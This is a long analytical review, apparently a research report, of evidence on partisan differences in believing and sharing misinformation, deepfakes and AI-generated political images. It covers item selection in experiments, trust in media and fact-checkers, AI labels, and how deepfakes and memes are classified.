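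A separate group of raters said that 65% of the true statements benefited the left and 10% benefited the right. Among the false statements, they said about 46% benefited the right and 23% the left. According to Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), 41% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats called it "definitely true" that Hillary Clinton had sold American uranium to Russia in exchange for donations. By comparison, 54% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans gave that answer for a true statement about dangerous overcrowding in Texas migrant facilities.

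Garrett and Bond scored how well each person told true statements from false ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect record gets 1. People scored better when more of the true statements, and fewer of the false ones, favored their own side. Garrett and Bond's estimates, applied to the actual mix of claims, imply that a Republican who judged statements exactly as a Democrat did would still have scored roughly 0.1 lower, solely because of which claims were popular. That gap is a fifth of the distance between guessing and a perfect record.

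Some difference remained after they accounted for the mix, though Ohio State University describes it as slight, and Garrett said the data couldn't explain it. Conservatives were also more inclined to call statements true regardless of content. A general distrust of information would not easily explain this, but a narrower distrust of the people who debunk claims could, since someone who ignores corrections will accept more claims.

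The remaining difference in judgment therefore seems small, and balancing the items nearly eliminated it in Clemm von Hohenberg's data. A larger part of the gap in false beliefs comes from the supply of claims. However, these findings concern belief, and people can share things they don't believe.

### From believing to sharing

In *Why do people spread false information online?*, the strongest predictor of whether people said they would share a false story was whether they thought it was true. More conservative participants also said they were more likely to share. Political congruence, or how well a story fits the reader's own politics, also increases sharing, and the effect seems about as large for false stories as for true ones. In an experiment from *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, the coefficient for congruence was 0.55 for fake news and 0.48 for true news.

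*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* pools experiments that tested whether reminding people about accuracy improves what they share. Among participants who got no reminder, more conservative people distinguished less between true and false headlines when deciding what to share. This link was twice as strong in the more representative samples as among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small tasks. Experiments that recruit from such sites may therefore understate the gap.

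The gap may also depend on the political mood. Zhu and Pechmann (2025) tested this at the University of California, Irvine, in *Political polarization triggers conservatives' misinformation spread to attain ingroup dominance*. Dolan (2025), in *Conservatives share more false claims in polarized settings, research reveals*, describes their three sharing experiments, which had 283, 581 and 288 participants. Participants first read quotes from political leaders (in two experiments) or a mock newsfeed of seven articles (in the other) that stressed either conflict or cooperation between the parties. They then rated how likely they were to share misleading posts that helped their own side.

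Conservatives were more willing than liberals to share the posts after reading about conflict, but about equally willing after reading about cooperation. Zhu and Pechmann attribute the change to a stronger desire among conservatives for their group to dominate when politics feels like a fight.

They found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 13,517 statements by public figures that PolitiFact rated between 2007 and 2022. The gap between conservatives and liberals grew as political news became more polarized and disappeared as polarization declined. PolitiFact chose which statements to check, but a constant bias in its choices couldn't explain these changes. To produce them, its staff would have had to scrutinize Republicans more in months when political news was more polarized.

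In Zhu and Pechmann's experiments, according to their 2024 summary, Republicans saw claims such as "Democratic Senators are secretly pro-Russia", while Democrats saw the same claims about Republicans. Swapping the party names keeps the wording the same but doesn't make the two versions equally plausible. After years of news about Trump and Russia, Democrats probably found their version easier to believe, which should have worked against the result. Zhu and Pechmann also used a claim that senators are manipulating gas prices, which is easier to believe about whichever party is in power.

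A more serious limit is that all the posts were misleading, so the results can't show whether conflict made conservatives more willing to share falsehoods in particular or anything that helped their side. Two of the experiments were also small, with about 70 people in each combination of ideology and reading material.

If the partisan gap does depend on conflict, it should be unusually wide in the Canadian and American counts of AI images on X, because both were taken during election campaigns. Counts from a quiet month might be closer to even.

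### When Republicans were less willing

Pretus, Javeed and colleagues (2024), in *The Misleading count*, got a different result. They wrote posts containing inaccurate information about political issues and made them look like tweets from leaders of the participant's own party. In their first experiment, with 803 American voters, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to share the posts they saw. In the second, with 804 British voters, Conservatives were much less willing than Labour supporters.

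For the third experiment, with 905 Americans, the researchers matched the posts for Democrats and Republicans on how accurate, familiar and noticeable people found them and on how strongly people felt about the issues. This time Republicans were slightly more willing to share, by 0.11 standard deviations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The American participants in both experiments were ordinary voters from the same online panel, so the posts are the most likely reason for the change. Much as in Clemm von Hohenberg's redrawn sets of headlines, the choice of items seems to have determined which side looked worse.

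These results also fit poorly with Zhu and Pechmann's. Half of the posts in the first experiment, and all of them in the third, concerned polarizing issues such as immigration. If conflict reliably made conservatives share more misinformation, Republicans should have been clearly more willing than Democrats to share the posts in at least one of these experiments. The two sets of experiments don't flatly contradict each other, though, because a post about a divisive issue may provoke less rivalry than a quote attacking the other party.

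Pretus and colleagues mainly wanted to test a remedy. Next to the usual count of likes, some posts showed how many users had tagged them as misleading. About 25% fewer participants said they were likely to share the posts when they believed members of their own party had done the tagging, and 12% fewer when they believed the tags came from users in general. The count had less effect on the right. In the first experiment, it lowered Democrats' average willingness to share by 0.36 points and Republicans' by 0.24. Republicans were less willing to share to begin with, so they had less room to fall, but they also responded less in the third experiment, where the posts were matched.

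The distrust explanation predicts a weaker response to warnings. But these warnings came from other users, and for half the participants from members of their own party, so distrust of journalists or universities isn't an obvious reason to ignore them.

### Do friends reward falsehoods?

*Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth* (Ghezae, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea that people share false stories because their friends approve. On this view, sharing an outrageous claim about the other party proves loyalty, and a false claim may prove it even better. In three surveys with 3,038 participants and 588 real headlines, participants were asked how sharing each headline would affect their reputation in their network.

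Participants expected more credit for sharing headlines that favored their party, but also more for sharing true headlines than false ones. Truth added at least as much expected credit for headlines that favored their party as for those that didn't. The researchers then examined more than 26,000 tweets that shared the same headlines, using likes per retweet as a measure of approval. False headlines earned no more approval than true ones.

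The heaviest sharers of fake news were a partial exception. Ghezae and colleagues identified 637 participants who said they would probably share more than half of the false headlines they saw. These people expected more credit for sharing headlines they believed were true, but whether a headline was actually true made no difference. They were poor at telling true headlines from false ones, but did not expect a reward for sharing headlines they thought were false.

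The main analyses combine Democrats and Republicans, so the average could still hide a modest reward for falsehood on one side. Also, unlike headlines, many AI images don't seriously claim anything, so friends who would think less of someone for sharing a false news report might still enjoy a picture of Trump dressed as the pope.

### A particular kind of conservative?

An average gap between the two sides might come from a small group within one of them. *Of Pandemics, Politics, and Personality* (Lawson and Kakkar, 2022) reported from eight studies with 4,642 participants that conservatives low in conscientiousness did most of the fake-news sharing. Conscientiousness is the trait of being diligent, responsible and careful. If this finding is right, the average would be a poor guide to how a typical conservative behaves.

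Lin, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Conscientiousness Does Not Moderate the Association Between Political Ideology and Susceptibility*, reanalyzed the data and ran five new studies with 2,433 people, but could not reproduce the result. According to R Street Institute's *Fake News and the People Who Share It*, they found that conservatives low in conscientiousness were more likely to share news, whether real or fake.

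That would be a difference in how much people share rather than in the proportion of it that is false. Someone who shares ten times as much of everything also shares ten times as much misinformation, without being any less careful about what is true.

Lawson and Kakkar's reply, *Resolving conflicting findings in misinformation research* (2024), reanalyzed 12 of the two teams' studies, covering 6,790 participants. Across 35 analyses, conscientiousness weakened the link between ideology and fake-news sharing when ideology was measured by support for Trump in 2016 or warmth toward Republicans, but not when it was measured by belief in God. The results also depended on the news items, which were then-current COVID-19 falsehoods in Lawson and Kakkar's studies and older political stories in those of Lin and colleagues. Kakkar discussed the results in an interview published by the Indian School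 of Business, *What Drives Contradictory Results in Misinformation Research* (2025).

With that many analyses, some were likely to support the original claim, and the remaining finding is narrower than the one Lawson and Kakkar first reported. Kakkar also said that identifying as a Republican once reliably predicted sharing fake news, but that newer studies give inconsistent results. If so, experiments from around 2016 to 2020, when many of the standard findings appeared, may overstate the current partisan difference in willingness to share.

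### Experiments with deepfakes

Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* and found only 22 studies on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behavior. In about ten of these, researchers asked people either whether they would share a deepfake or whether they remembered having shared one by mistake. People who never found out that a video was fake could not have reported sharing it by mistake. None of the studies observed real-life behavior.

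Several of the studies examined politics, but they mostly tested whether people respond differently to deepfakes that fit their views. In one, by Lee and Shin, people were more likely to believe and share deepfake news that supported their own position. In another, people who hated a party or politician were more likely to share deepfakes that made that party or politician look bad. Neither result shows whether the left or the right shares more deepfakes. They do suggest that testing people with an unflattering deepfake of a Democrat would make Republicans seem more likely to share deepfakes, and that using one of a Republican would have the opposite effect.

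*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) describes one of the largest deepfake experiments, conducted with 5,724 Americans in the fall of 2020. The experiment placed a made-up scandal about the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren in an imitation Facebook feed. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024). Because the scandal involved only one Democrat, this part of the study can't be used to compare how easily each side falls for a fake about its opponents.

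In a second task, the same people watched eight videos and tried to tell the deepfakes from the real ones. Party affected their judgments of the real videos more than of the fakes. When they saw a real clip of Barack Obama appearing to hint at a deal with Russia's president, 50% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats believed it was authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging people to take precautions against COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Members of both parties often dismissed real videos that didn't fit their views.

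The deepfakes also varied widely in how easy they were to detect. Only 21% of viewers identified a fake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about taxes, while 89% identified a fake of Trump announcing his resignation. An experiment that happened to use more obvious fakes of one party's politicians could easily report a partisan difference that came from its choice of videos.

A more recent experiment used content that wasn't tied to either party. Researchers at Utah Valley University made real and fake videos arguing for and against a fictional ballot measure, then showed one to each of 632 people. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports that almost 60% of those who saw a fake said it was real, and that no political group could reliably spot the fakes. Only about 300 people saw fakes, so the study could have missed a difference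 of several percentage points between Democrats and Republicans. But it gives no reason to think that people on the right share more deepfakes because they are much worse at detecting them.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake scandal videos damaged a politician's reputation but text-only fakes did not. This conflicts with Barari and colleagues' finding that video is no more powerful than other formats. Like theirs, Dan's experiment measured how deepfakes affect viewers, so it doesn't show who would have shared the videos.

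### What an AI label changes

If people share AI images because they mistake them for photographs, a label saying that AI made the image should reduce sharing. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Each person saw one post with a misleading AI image that had already circulated online, with either no label or one of several.

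In the first experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the image reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. Willingness to share the post fell by only 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and both drops could be due to chance. In the first experiment, people were less willing to share when the label called the image "manipulated" or "false".

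The margin of error on the first sharing estimate runs from a drop of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08, so the label may have reduced sharing about as much as it reduced belief. Both effects are small, and the effect on sharing is harder to distinguish from zero. Some people surely share AI images knowing they are fake and not caring, but these estimates don't show that people generally do.

AI labels on text have had mixed results. According to Wittenberg and colleagues' summary, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people rated headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), almost 95% of the people who saw an AI label on a policy message believed the label, but the message persuaded them as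 much as it did people who saw no label.

There is little evidence on whether AI labels affect the two parties differently. Wittenberg and colleagues found small, inconsistent differences between subgroups, such as by age or digital literacy, and their main results combine people of all political views. Detecting a difference between parties takes far more participants than detecting an overall effect, and the overall effect on sharing was already too small to measure well. Pretus and colleagues found that warnings worked less well on the right, but they tested tags about accuracy, so the result may not apply to labels about how an image was made.

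### Saying and doing

Nearly all of these experiments measure sharing by asking people how likely they would be to share a post. Pretus and colleagues point out that such answers are highly correlated with real sharing but may exaggerate how much people share. In Ghezae and colleagues' surveys, 21% of participants said they would probably share most of the false headlines they saw. The supersharers who posted most of a voter panel's fake news on Twitter in 2020 made up only 0.3% of the panel, so most people who say they are likely to share such posts evidently never do.

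Surveys and platform counts can therefore give very different gaps without either being wrong. A difference too small for most experiments to detect could still produce a clear gap on a platform where a few accounts do most of the sharing. Suppose willingness to share follows a bell curve on each side, with the same spread, and the right's average is 0.11 standard deviations higher, as in Pretus and colleagues' third experiment. A randomly chosen conservative would be more willing to share than a randomly chosen liberal only about 53% of the time. But if the two sides were equally large, conservatives would outnumber liberals by about 1.4 to 1 among the most willing 0.3% of people. With an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the ratio would be about 2.5 to 1. These figures are only an illustration, because real sharing is much more concentrated than a bell curve.

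Survey questions also leave out who will see a post. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, which included an experiment with 1,735 Democrats and Republicans, found that people shared more partisan news when they expected like-minded people to see it. A Republican whose followers are nearly all Republicans and a Democrat with a more mixed following might give the same survey answers but share differently online.

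Finally, survey panels recruit individual people, so they are unlikely to include whoever ran the pro-Trump avatar accounts on TikTok.

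## Surveys on trust in institutions and tolerance of fakes

Survey panels record what ordinary Republicans and Democrats think of journalists, fact-checkers and AI. Those opinions are the main evidence for a common explanation of the partisan gap, which is that people on the right distrust the institutions that warn them about fakes.

The explanation is that people who distrust news organizations, fact-checkers and platforms discount their corrections and labels, rely on other sources instead, and then share more of what those sources supply, including falsehoods and perhaps AI images. If distrust makes people discount corrections, warnings should work less well on distrustful people in either party. If it leads them to other sources, alternative sites should have unusually distrustful audiences. If differences in trust explain the whole partisan gap, a Republican and a Democrat who trust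 the media equally should share about the same amount of false or synthetic material.

### How much each party trusts the news

In September 2026, 22% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats told Gallup that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, compared with 8% and 51% a year earlier, according to *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), a survey of 5,193 adults from the same month, found higher levels because it used a looser measure, counting anyone with "a lot of or some" trust in information from a given source. The table gives some of Pew's results since 2016, grouping independents with the party they lean toward.

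| Date | National news: Republicans | National news: Democrats | Social media: Republicans | Social media: Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 70% | 83% | 32% | 36% |
| June 2021 | 35% | 78% | 19% | 34% |
| September 2024 | 40% | 78% | 37% | 38% |
| March 2025 | 53% | 81% | 45% | 38% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 73% | 37% | 40% |

In September 2024, when Chen and colleagues were collecting AI images from X, Republicans trusted social media almost as much as national news, while Democrats trusted national news twice as much as Republicans did. This fits the idea that people who distrust national news turn to other sources, where they find different things to share.

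The gap between the parties in trust of national news has since narrowed from 38 points to 23. If distrust drives sharing, the partisan gap in sharing AI images on X should have narrowed too. Repeating the 2024 count would test this. The wording of poll questions may also affect whether trust appears to be recovering. Pew and Gallup ask about the news media in general, but YouGov (2026) asked Americans about 48 major outlets by name and reported growing distrust of many of them.

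Recent figures on fact-checkers are scarcer. In 2019, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats told Pew that fact-checkers tend to favor one side (Walker and Gottfried, 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*). The difference was smaller in Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025), where 73% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said platforms could rely on independent fact-checkers to verify health posts.

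The partisan gap in trust is even smaller when people judge actual fact-checks. In an experiment in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Biden supporters rated their trust in the fact-checks at 0.64 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Trump supporters rated theirs at 0.56. The difference is about half a point on the seven-point scale that participants used. Many Republicans who call fact-checkers biased must still find a particular fact-check fairly convincing.

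### Republicans' change of mind about X

Republicans used to distrust the platforms as well. In 2020 about nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that social media companies censored political views, according to Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020). Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site’s politics* (2025) reports that the share of Republican users who called the site mostly good for American democracy rose from 17% in 2021, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, to 58% in early 2025. Among Democratic users it fell from 47% to 17%.

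Views on misleading content changed just as much. In 2021, similar shares of both parties' users said that inaccurate or misleading information was a major problem on the site. By 2023, 68% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said so, and by 2025 the gap was nearly 50 points. These figures leave out people who quit, presumably the unhappiest Democrats most of all, so the gap among the original users may have grown even more.

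Distrust of the platform is therefore a poor explanation for the partisan gap in AI images on X, since researchers counted those images after Republicans had come to view the site more favorably. Indifference to misleading posts might explain more, because people who don't see such posts as a problem have less reason to avoid sharing them. But people may also deny that there is a problem because others blame their side for it.

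### Do distrustful people share more?

Testing whether distrust of the media explains the partisan gap in sharing requires data on both how much people trust the media and what they posted. *Why Do People Share Ideologically Extreme, False, and Misleading Content* combined survey answers with data from Facebook and Twitter to study the sharing of countermedia, meaning extreme material that uses false or misleading claims to counter mainstream news. It considered trust in the news media, social trust and ideological extremity. But a measure of extremity does not distinguish the far left from the far right, so even a strong effect of distrust would not show how much of the gap between left and right distrust explains.

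*Hyperpartisan Alternative and Conspiracy Media Users* matched surveys with browsing records in Germany and Switzerland around the first COVID-19 lockdowns. People who visited alternative sites strongly distrusted the government and tended to have extreme political views.

It is less clear whether distrust of mainstream news comes before countermedia use or after it. Hopp, Ferrucci and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same people twice for *Mainstream News Media Trust, Countermedia Attendance, and Political Learning*. Those with less trust in mainstream news used more countermedia, but a further model suggested that frequent use also lowers trust. Some people may start reading these sites for other reasons and come to distrust mainstream news as a result.

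None of these studies reports how much of the partisan gap in sharing remains between people with equal trust. Clemm von Hohenberg came closest by controlling for media trust, which made little difference, but that result concerns belief. For sharing, a rough calculation can at least indicate how much trust could explain:

**link explained by distrust = (correlation between conservatism and distrust) × (effect of distrust on sharing)**

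In Clemm von Hohenberg's sample, conservatism and distrust of the media had a correlation of 0.32. In Rao and colleagues' data on COVID-19 tweets, conservatism and sharing unreliable sites had a correlation of 0.198. For distrust to account for the whole link between conservatism and sharing, each standard deviation of distrust would have to raise the sharing of unreliable material by 0.198 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.62, standard deviations among people with the same ideology. That would be an unusually strong effect for a single attitude. With a more ordinary effect of 0.2, distrust would account for about a third of the link.

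These correlations come from different groups of people, so the result is only a rough guide to scale. The calculation understates the importance of trust to the extent that survey questions measure it imperfectly, and overstates it if reading countermedia causes distrust.

Distrust could also affect conservatives and liberals differently, because their alternatives to mainstream news differ. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) compared tweets using the 0-to-100 reliability scores that the company NewsGuard gives to news sites. In its random sample, the middle half of tweets linking to left-leaning outlets scored between 80 and 100, while the middle half of those linking to right-leaning outlets scored between 30 and 69.5. The paper attributes the gap to the supply of news rather than to the people sharing it. A conservative who gives up on mainstream newspapers may therefore end up with less reliable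 news than an equally distrustful liberal.

### Distrust can mean believing nothing

People who distrust every source might disbelieve both a fake and its correction. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants who trusted the news media more found articles containing disinformation more trustworthy. Trust made them more accepting of news in general, including false news.

An experiment with AI fact-checkers had broadly similar results. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) compared liberals' and conservatives' trust in headlines before a chatbot checked them. Conservatives trusted some true headlines less than liberals did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on false ones. The chatbot's corrections then helped both groups, even though its explanations had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

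People don't always ignore a source they consider biased. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) tested warnings from a fact-checker that conservatives rated as strongly liberal (1.40 on a scale where 4 was neutral). Its warnings about false pro-liberal stories still reduced conservatives' belief in them, probably because people don't expect a liberal fact-checker to correct its own side. The result is weaker evidence that such warnings would work on the stories conservatives are most likely to share, since conservatives would expect a liberal fact-checker to attack those.

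Republicans' skepticism extends to their own party. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults, 32% of Republicans said their own party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, while 22% of Democrats said the same of theirs. Many people who share a campaign's material may therefore not be vouching for its accuracy.

Distrust also seems to affect which falsehoods people share more than how many. In *Moral leniency towards belief-consistent disinformation may help explain its spread*, 251 people rated how likely they were to spread false stories favorable or unfavorable to the government. Trust in government did not predict their willingness to spread false stories in general. But each extra point of trust, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a drop of 0.30 points in willingness to spread unfavorable stories and, by the same regression, a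 rise of about 0.19 points for favorable ones.

### Trust follows the party in power

If distrust works this way, Democrats should now be sharing more material against the federal government, because their trust in it has fallen sharply. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while the share among Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. The AI videos of people defying immigration officers that spread in January 2026 fit this prediction, but nobody knows which party's supporters shared most of them.

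Such large changes in two years also make trust less likely to be an independent cause. Fortune (2026) notes that independents came to trust government information less under Biden and did not shift under Trump, so the return of a Republican president is the likely reason for the partisan swing. On vaccines, about six in ten people in every group, including both parties' supporters, had little or no trust in what the government told them.

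Republicans' trust in national news rose from 40% to 53% between September 2024 and March 2025, although news organizations had not changed owners. Pew researcher Elisa Shearer told the Associated Press that it was hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the new Republican administration. The long-term pattern also suggests political influence. According to Fischer, Trump's election in 2016 made the gap between the parties' trust in the media historically wide.

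If leaders shape their followers' trust in institutions, distrust may be one of the ways elite cues affect sharing rather than a competing explanation. Adding the two effects together would then count the effect of distrust that comes from leaders twice.

### What people think of AI content

Republicans are less hostile to AI than Democrats. In the poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 42% of Democrats called AI mostly bad, 15 points more than among Republicans, and only 14% of Democrats called it mostly good. But opinions of AI in general also reflect views on chatbots, jobs and data centers, so they may not apply to fake pictures.

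Twenty percent of Republican campaign consultants and 11% of Democratic ones said it would be ethical to make a whole campaign ad with AI and not tell the public. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68% and 56%. Disclosure increased approval by almost the same amount in both parties (48 and 45 points), which suggests that Republican and Democratic consultants differ more in their comfort with AI than in how much they value disclosure.

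Even that small difference in tolerance may not exist among the public. In a 2024 poll, 72% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats objected to politicians posting AI content without a label. If the poll had 300 or 400 respondents from each party, as is typical of national polls, chance alone could produce a six-point difference, so the result doesn't show that Republicans are stricter. But it counts against the idea that people on the right share more AI images because they find it more acceptable.

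Republicans' tolerance of fakes could still depend on the politician's party. Those asked in 2024 about "politicians" may have pictured a Democrat, and might have been more forgiving if they had pictured Trump. Pollsters could test this by naming a Republican politician to half the respondents and a Democratic one to the other half. The poll also came before the White House started posting altered pictures of its opponents. Finally, an average is weak evidence about the few accounts that post most AI images, which could all belong to the 28% of Republicans who did not object.

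Fewer surveys break down confidence in spotting fakes by party, and those that do mostly ask about news in general. In August 2025, 48% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats said they often came across news they thought was inaccurate, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans more likely to come across news they think is inaccurate*. Republicans were also more likely to find it hard to know what was true. Overconfidence therefore doesn't look like the reason people on the right share more fakes, and some may instead have decided that there is no point in checking.

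People of all views may trust pictures more than they should. In AP-NORC's survey, 29% of adults said they were very likely to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it, compared with 17% if the media had verified it. People could therefore be more inclined to believe a realistic fake than the journalist who debunks it. AP-NORC did not report the results for this question by party.

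### Tolerating false claims from politicians

The clearest evidence of greater tolerance on the right comes from a Canadian study of false claims rather than AI. *The politicization of attitudes towards misinformation* (Lavigne, 2026) describes an experiment run during the 2021 federal election. Respondents judged how acceptable it was for politicians to spread false information about climate change and COVID-19, with the politicians' purpose varied at random. Most called it unacceptable, but people with right-wing views and those who opposed government action on these issues were more tolerant.

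A second study, during Quebec's 2022 election, found that right-wing citizens were less likely to believe that an impartial truth exists. They were also more indifferent to misinformation and less supportive of measures against it. These attitudes might help explain the higher rate of AI images among right-leaning Canadians on X, which is hard to attribute to cues from Canadian Conservative leaders.

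The choice of issues may have affected the first result. A person who opposes climate policy will probably imagine a false claim that helps their own side. People on the left might be equally lenient about a falsehood on an issue where they oppose the government. Lavigne also suggests that people on the right may see public talk about misinformation as biased against them. They may hear a question about "combatting misinformation" as a question about silencing conservatives.

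*The Hostile Misinformation Effect* (van Erkel, Hameleers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,045 people in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland around the 2024 European elections. Respondents believed that misinformation targeted their own party much more than its opponents, and this belief was stronger on the right. Someone who thinks the other side lies more may feel justified in sharing a fake in response, or may just tell a pollster that complaints about their own side are exaggerated.

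This could also be why right-wing Canadians were more tolerant of false claims while American Republicans objected to unlabeled AI content at least as often as Democrats. Someone has to decide what counts as misinformation, and people on the right may suspect that person of bias. Whether AI made a picture is a question of fact, so a Republican can want it labeled without trusting a fact-checker to decide what is true.

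## Content analysis of jokes, memes and deception

Most people in both parties object when politicians post unlabeled AI content, but they may mind much less when a picture is too silly to fool anybody. Michigan Public (2024) describes images that Trump's supporters made during the 2024 campaign, showing him riding a lion, posing as a bodybuilder or performing at a rock concert with a *Star Wars* stormtrooper. People who share these images are showing support for Trump, and hardly anyone would call that lying.

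According to the humor explanation, the right shares more AI images largely because it shares more openly fake jokes, tributes and insults. If this is right, a count of AI images is a poor measure of how much either side deceives people. Testing the explanation requires sorting the images by whether they are openly fake or deceptive.

### Four kinds of political deepfake

*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject.

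| Type | Realistic? | Treatment of subject | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Hostile | 11.6% | An opponent making an offensive remark he never made |
| Glowfake | Yes | Flattering | 10.1% | A candidate giving a powerful speech that never happened |
| Foefake | No | Hostile | 34.8% | An opponent as Darth Vader |
| Fanfake | No | Flattering | 43.5% | A candidate as a Marvel superhero |

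More than three-quarters were therefore unrealistic. The percentages fit counts of 8, 7, 24 and 30, which add up to 69, so the team probably left one case unclassified. With so few cases, the true share of darkfakes could be anywhere from about 6% to 21%, even if the 69 were a random sample.

The cases are not a random sample. They come from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. Its staff start with news reports about prominent deepfakes, then follow links to related articles and English-language social media posts. A darkfake that fools everyone never gets reported as a fake, so darkfakes may be more common than the table suggests. But the database must also miss many fanfakes, because journalists have little reason to cover each new picture of Trump on a lion.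 It is hard to tell which omission is larger.

The database's coders also record each sharer's apparent goal, such as satire or damage to a reputation, which Walker and colleagues acknowledge takes subjective inference. Sorting by realism and tone takes less guesswork, but realism isn't the same as deception. The picture of Trump with a walker would be a darkfake even if Edwards meant it as a joke. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* includes a California candidate with laryngitis who deceived nobody when he openly used a realistic clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

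Wack and colleagues don't report which side shared the deepfakes. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, come closer by reporting the party of the people depicted in 231 deepfakes from the same election, some of them from the same database. Republicans were the subject of 51.5%, Democrats of 35.5%, and both parties of the remaining 13%. The researchers call these people "targets", but a fanfake flatters its subject. A Republican who posts Trump as Superman and a Democrat who posts Trump in prison both add to the Republican figure. At least 149 of the 231 appeared on six days in mid-August 2024, so the split may describe that week better than it describes the campaign.

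Even without a party breakdown, the mix of types limits what could be causing the gap. Suppose the two sides post equally many images overall, and the 54 unrealistic deepfakes in Wack and colleagues' sample divide evenly, 27 to each side. Even if the right posted all 15 of the realistic ones, it would have 42 deepfakes to the left's 27:

**R = 42 / 27 ≈ 1.56**

On X, the Canadian R was about 1.6 after correcting for the detector's errors. If the Canadian images had a similar mix, the right must have shared more of the unrealistic ones too. This is a decent argument for the humor explanation, but it holds only if prominent American deepfakes resemble the images the detector flagged in Canada, many of which were logos and other non-political material.

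### Memes on Instagram

Chang and colleagues distinguish between whether an image is a meme and whether it was made with AI. A meme is an image or phrase that people modify, usually for humor, and pass around. A language model classified about 10% of their election images as memes, and 15.3% of those memes were AI-generated. One showed Trump on a poster modeled on *Back to the Future*, and another showed Joe Biden's head on a cyborg, supposedly ready for the debate.

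The researchers then estimated how each property was related to likes and comments, adjusting for follower count. Memes got 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more engagement than other posts. AI images that weren't memes got less engagement than ordinary images. But AI-generated memes got more engagement than the sum of these two effects would predict, so AI images seem to help memes without attracting much attention by themselves. Accounts that are good at memes may also have been quicker to try AI, in which case some of the extra engagement is due to the accounts rather than the AI images.

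Roughly seven in ten of the AI images were not memes. AI-generated images were 5.2% of the total, and AI-generated memes were about 1.5% (15.3% of 10%). Some of the non-memes would still be openly fake even without a caption, such as a picture of Kamala Harris as Captain America.

Chang and colleagues give AI shares of 11% to 16% for messages supporting or attacking each party. These four figures are probably shares of memes rather than of all posts, because they are far above the overall AI share of 5.2% and close to the 15.3% for memes. If so, memes that favored Democrats were about as likely as memes that favored Republicans to use AI, or slightly more likely. Among the 139 most prominent accounts, left-leaning sources also posted more memes than right-leaning ones. There is no evidence in the Instagram data that the right jokes more, with or without AI.

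Two research assistants checked 500 images and found the automated labels 85% to 92% accurate. This doesn't show that the labels identify synthetic images well, because if about 5% of images are synthetic, a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the time.

### Memes for money

Some people who post political fakes don't care about politics. An essay from The Conversation, reprinted as News Arena India's *AI politics* (2025), argues that AI political videos are mostly memes and a way to make money. The essay doesn't count videos or compare the parties. Its main example of the profit motive is a Facebook user called "USA Journey 897", who used to post real police videos along with AI clips of people riding tigers. After OpenAI released a new version of its video generator Sora on September 30, 2025, the account switched to posting several fake deportation videos a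 day. Most drew hundreds of thousands of views, and one, of a Walmart employee being detained, drew more than four million. Platforms pay creators for popular posts, and the essay says people typically run such accounts from overseas.

The essay also cites an audit by the publication Indicator, whose researchers posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled fewer than a third. That rate is for the researchers' own test posts, although the summary in Ground News' *AI-generated political videos are more about memes and money* (2025) makes it sound like the rate for political videos. Viewers therefore can't count on a platform to tell them which videos are synthetic, but the audit gives no reason to think that labels are missing more often on one side.

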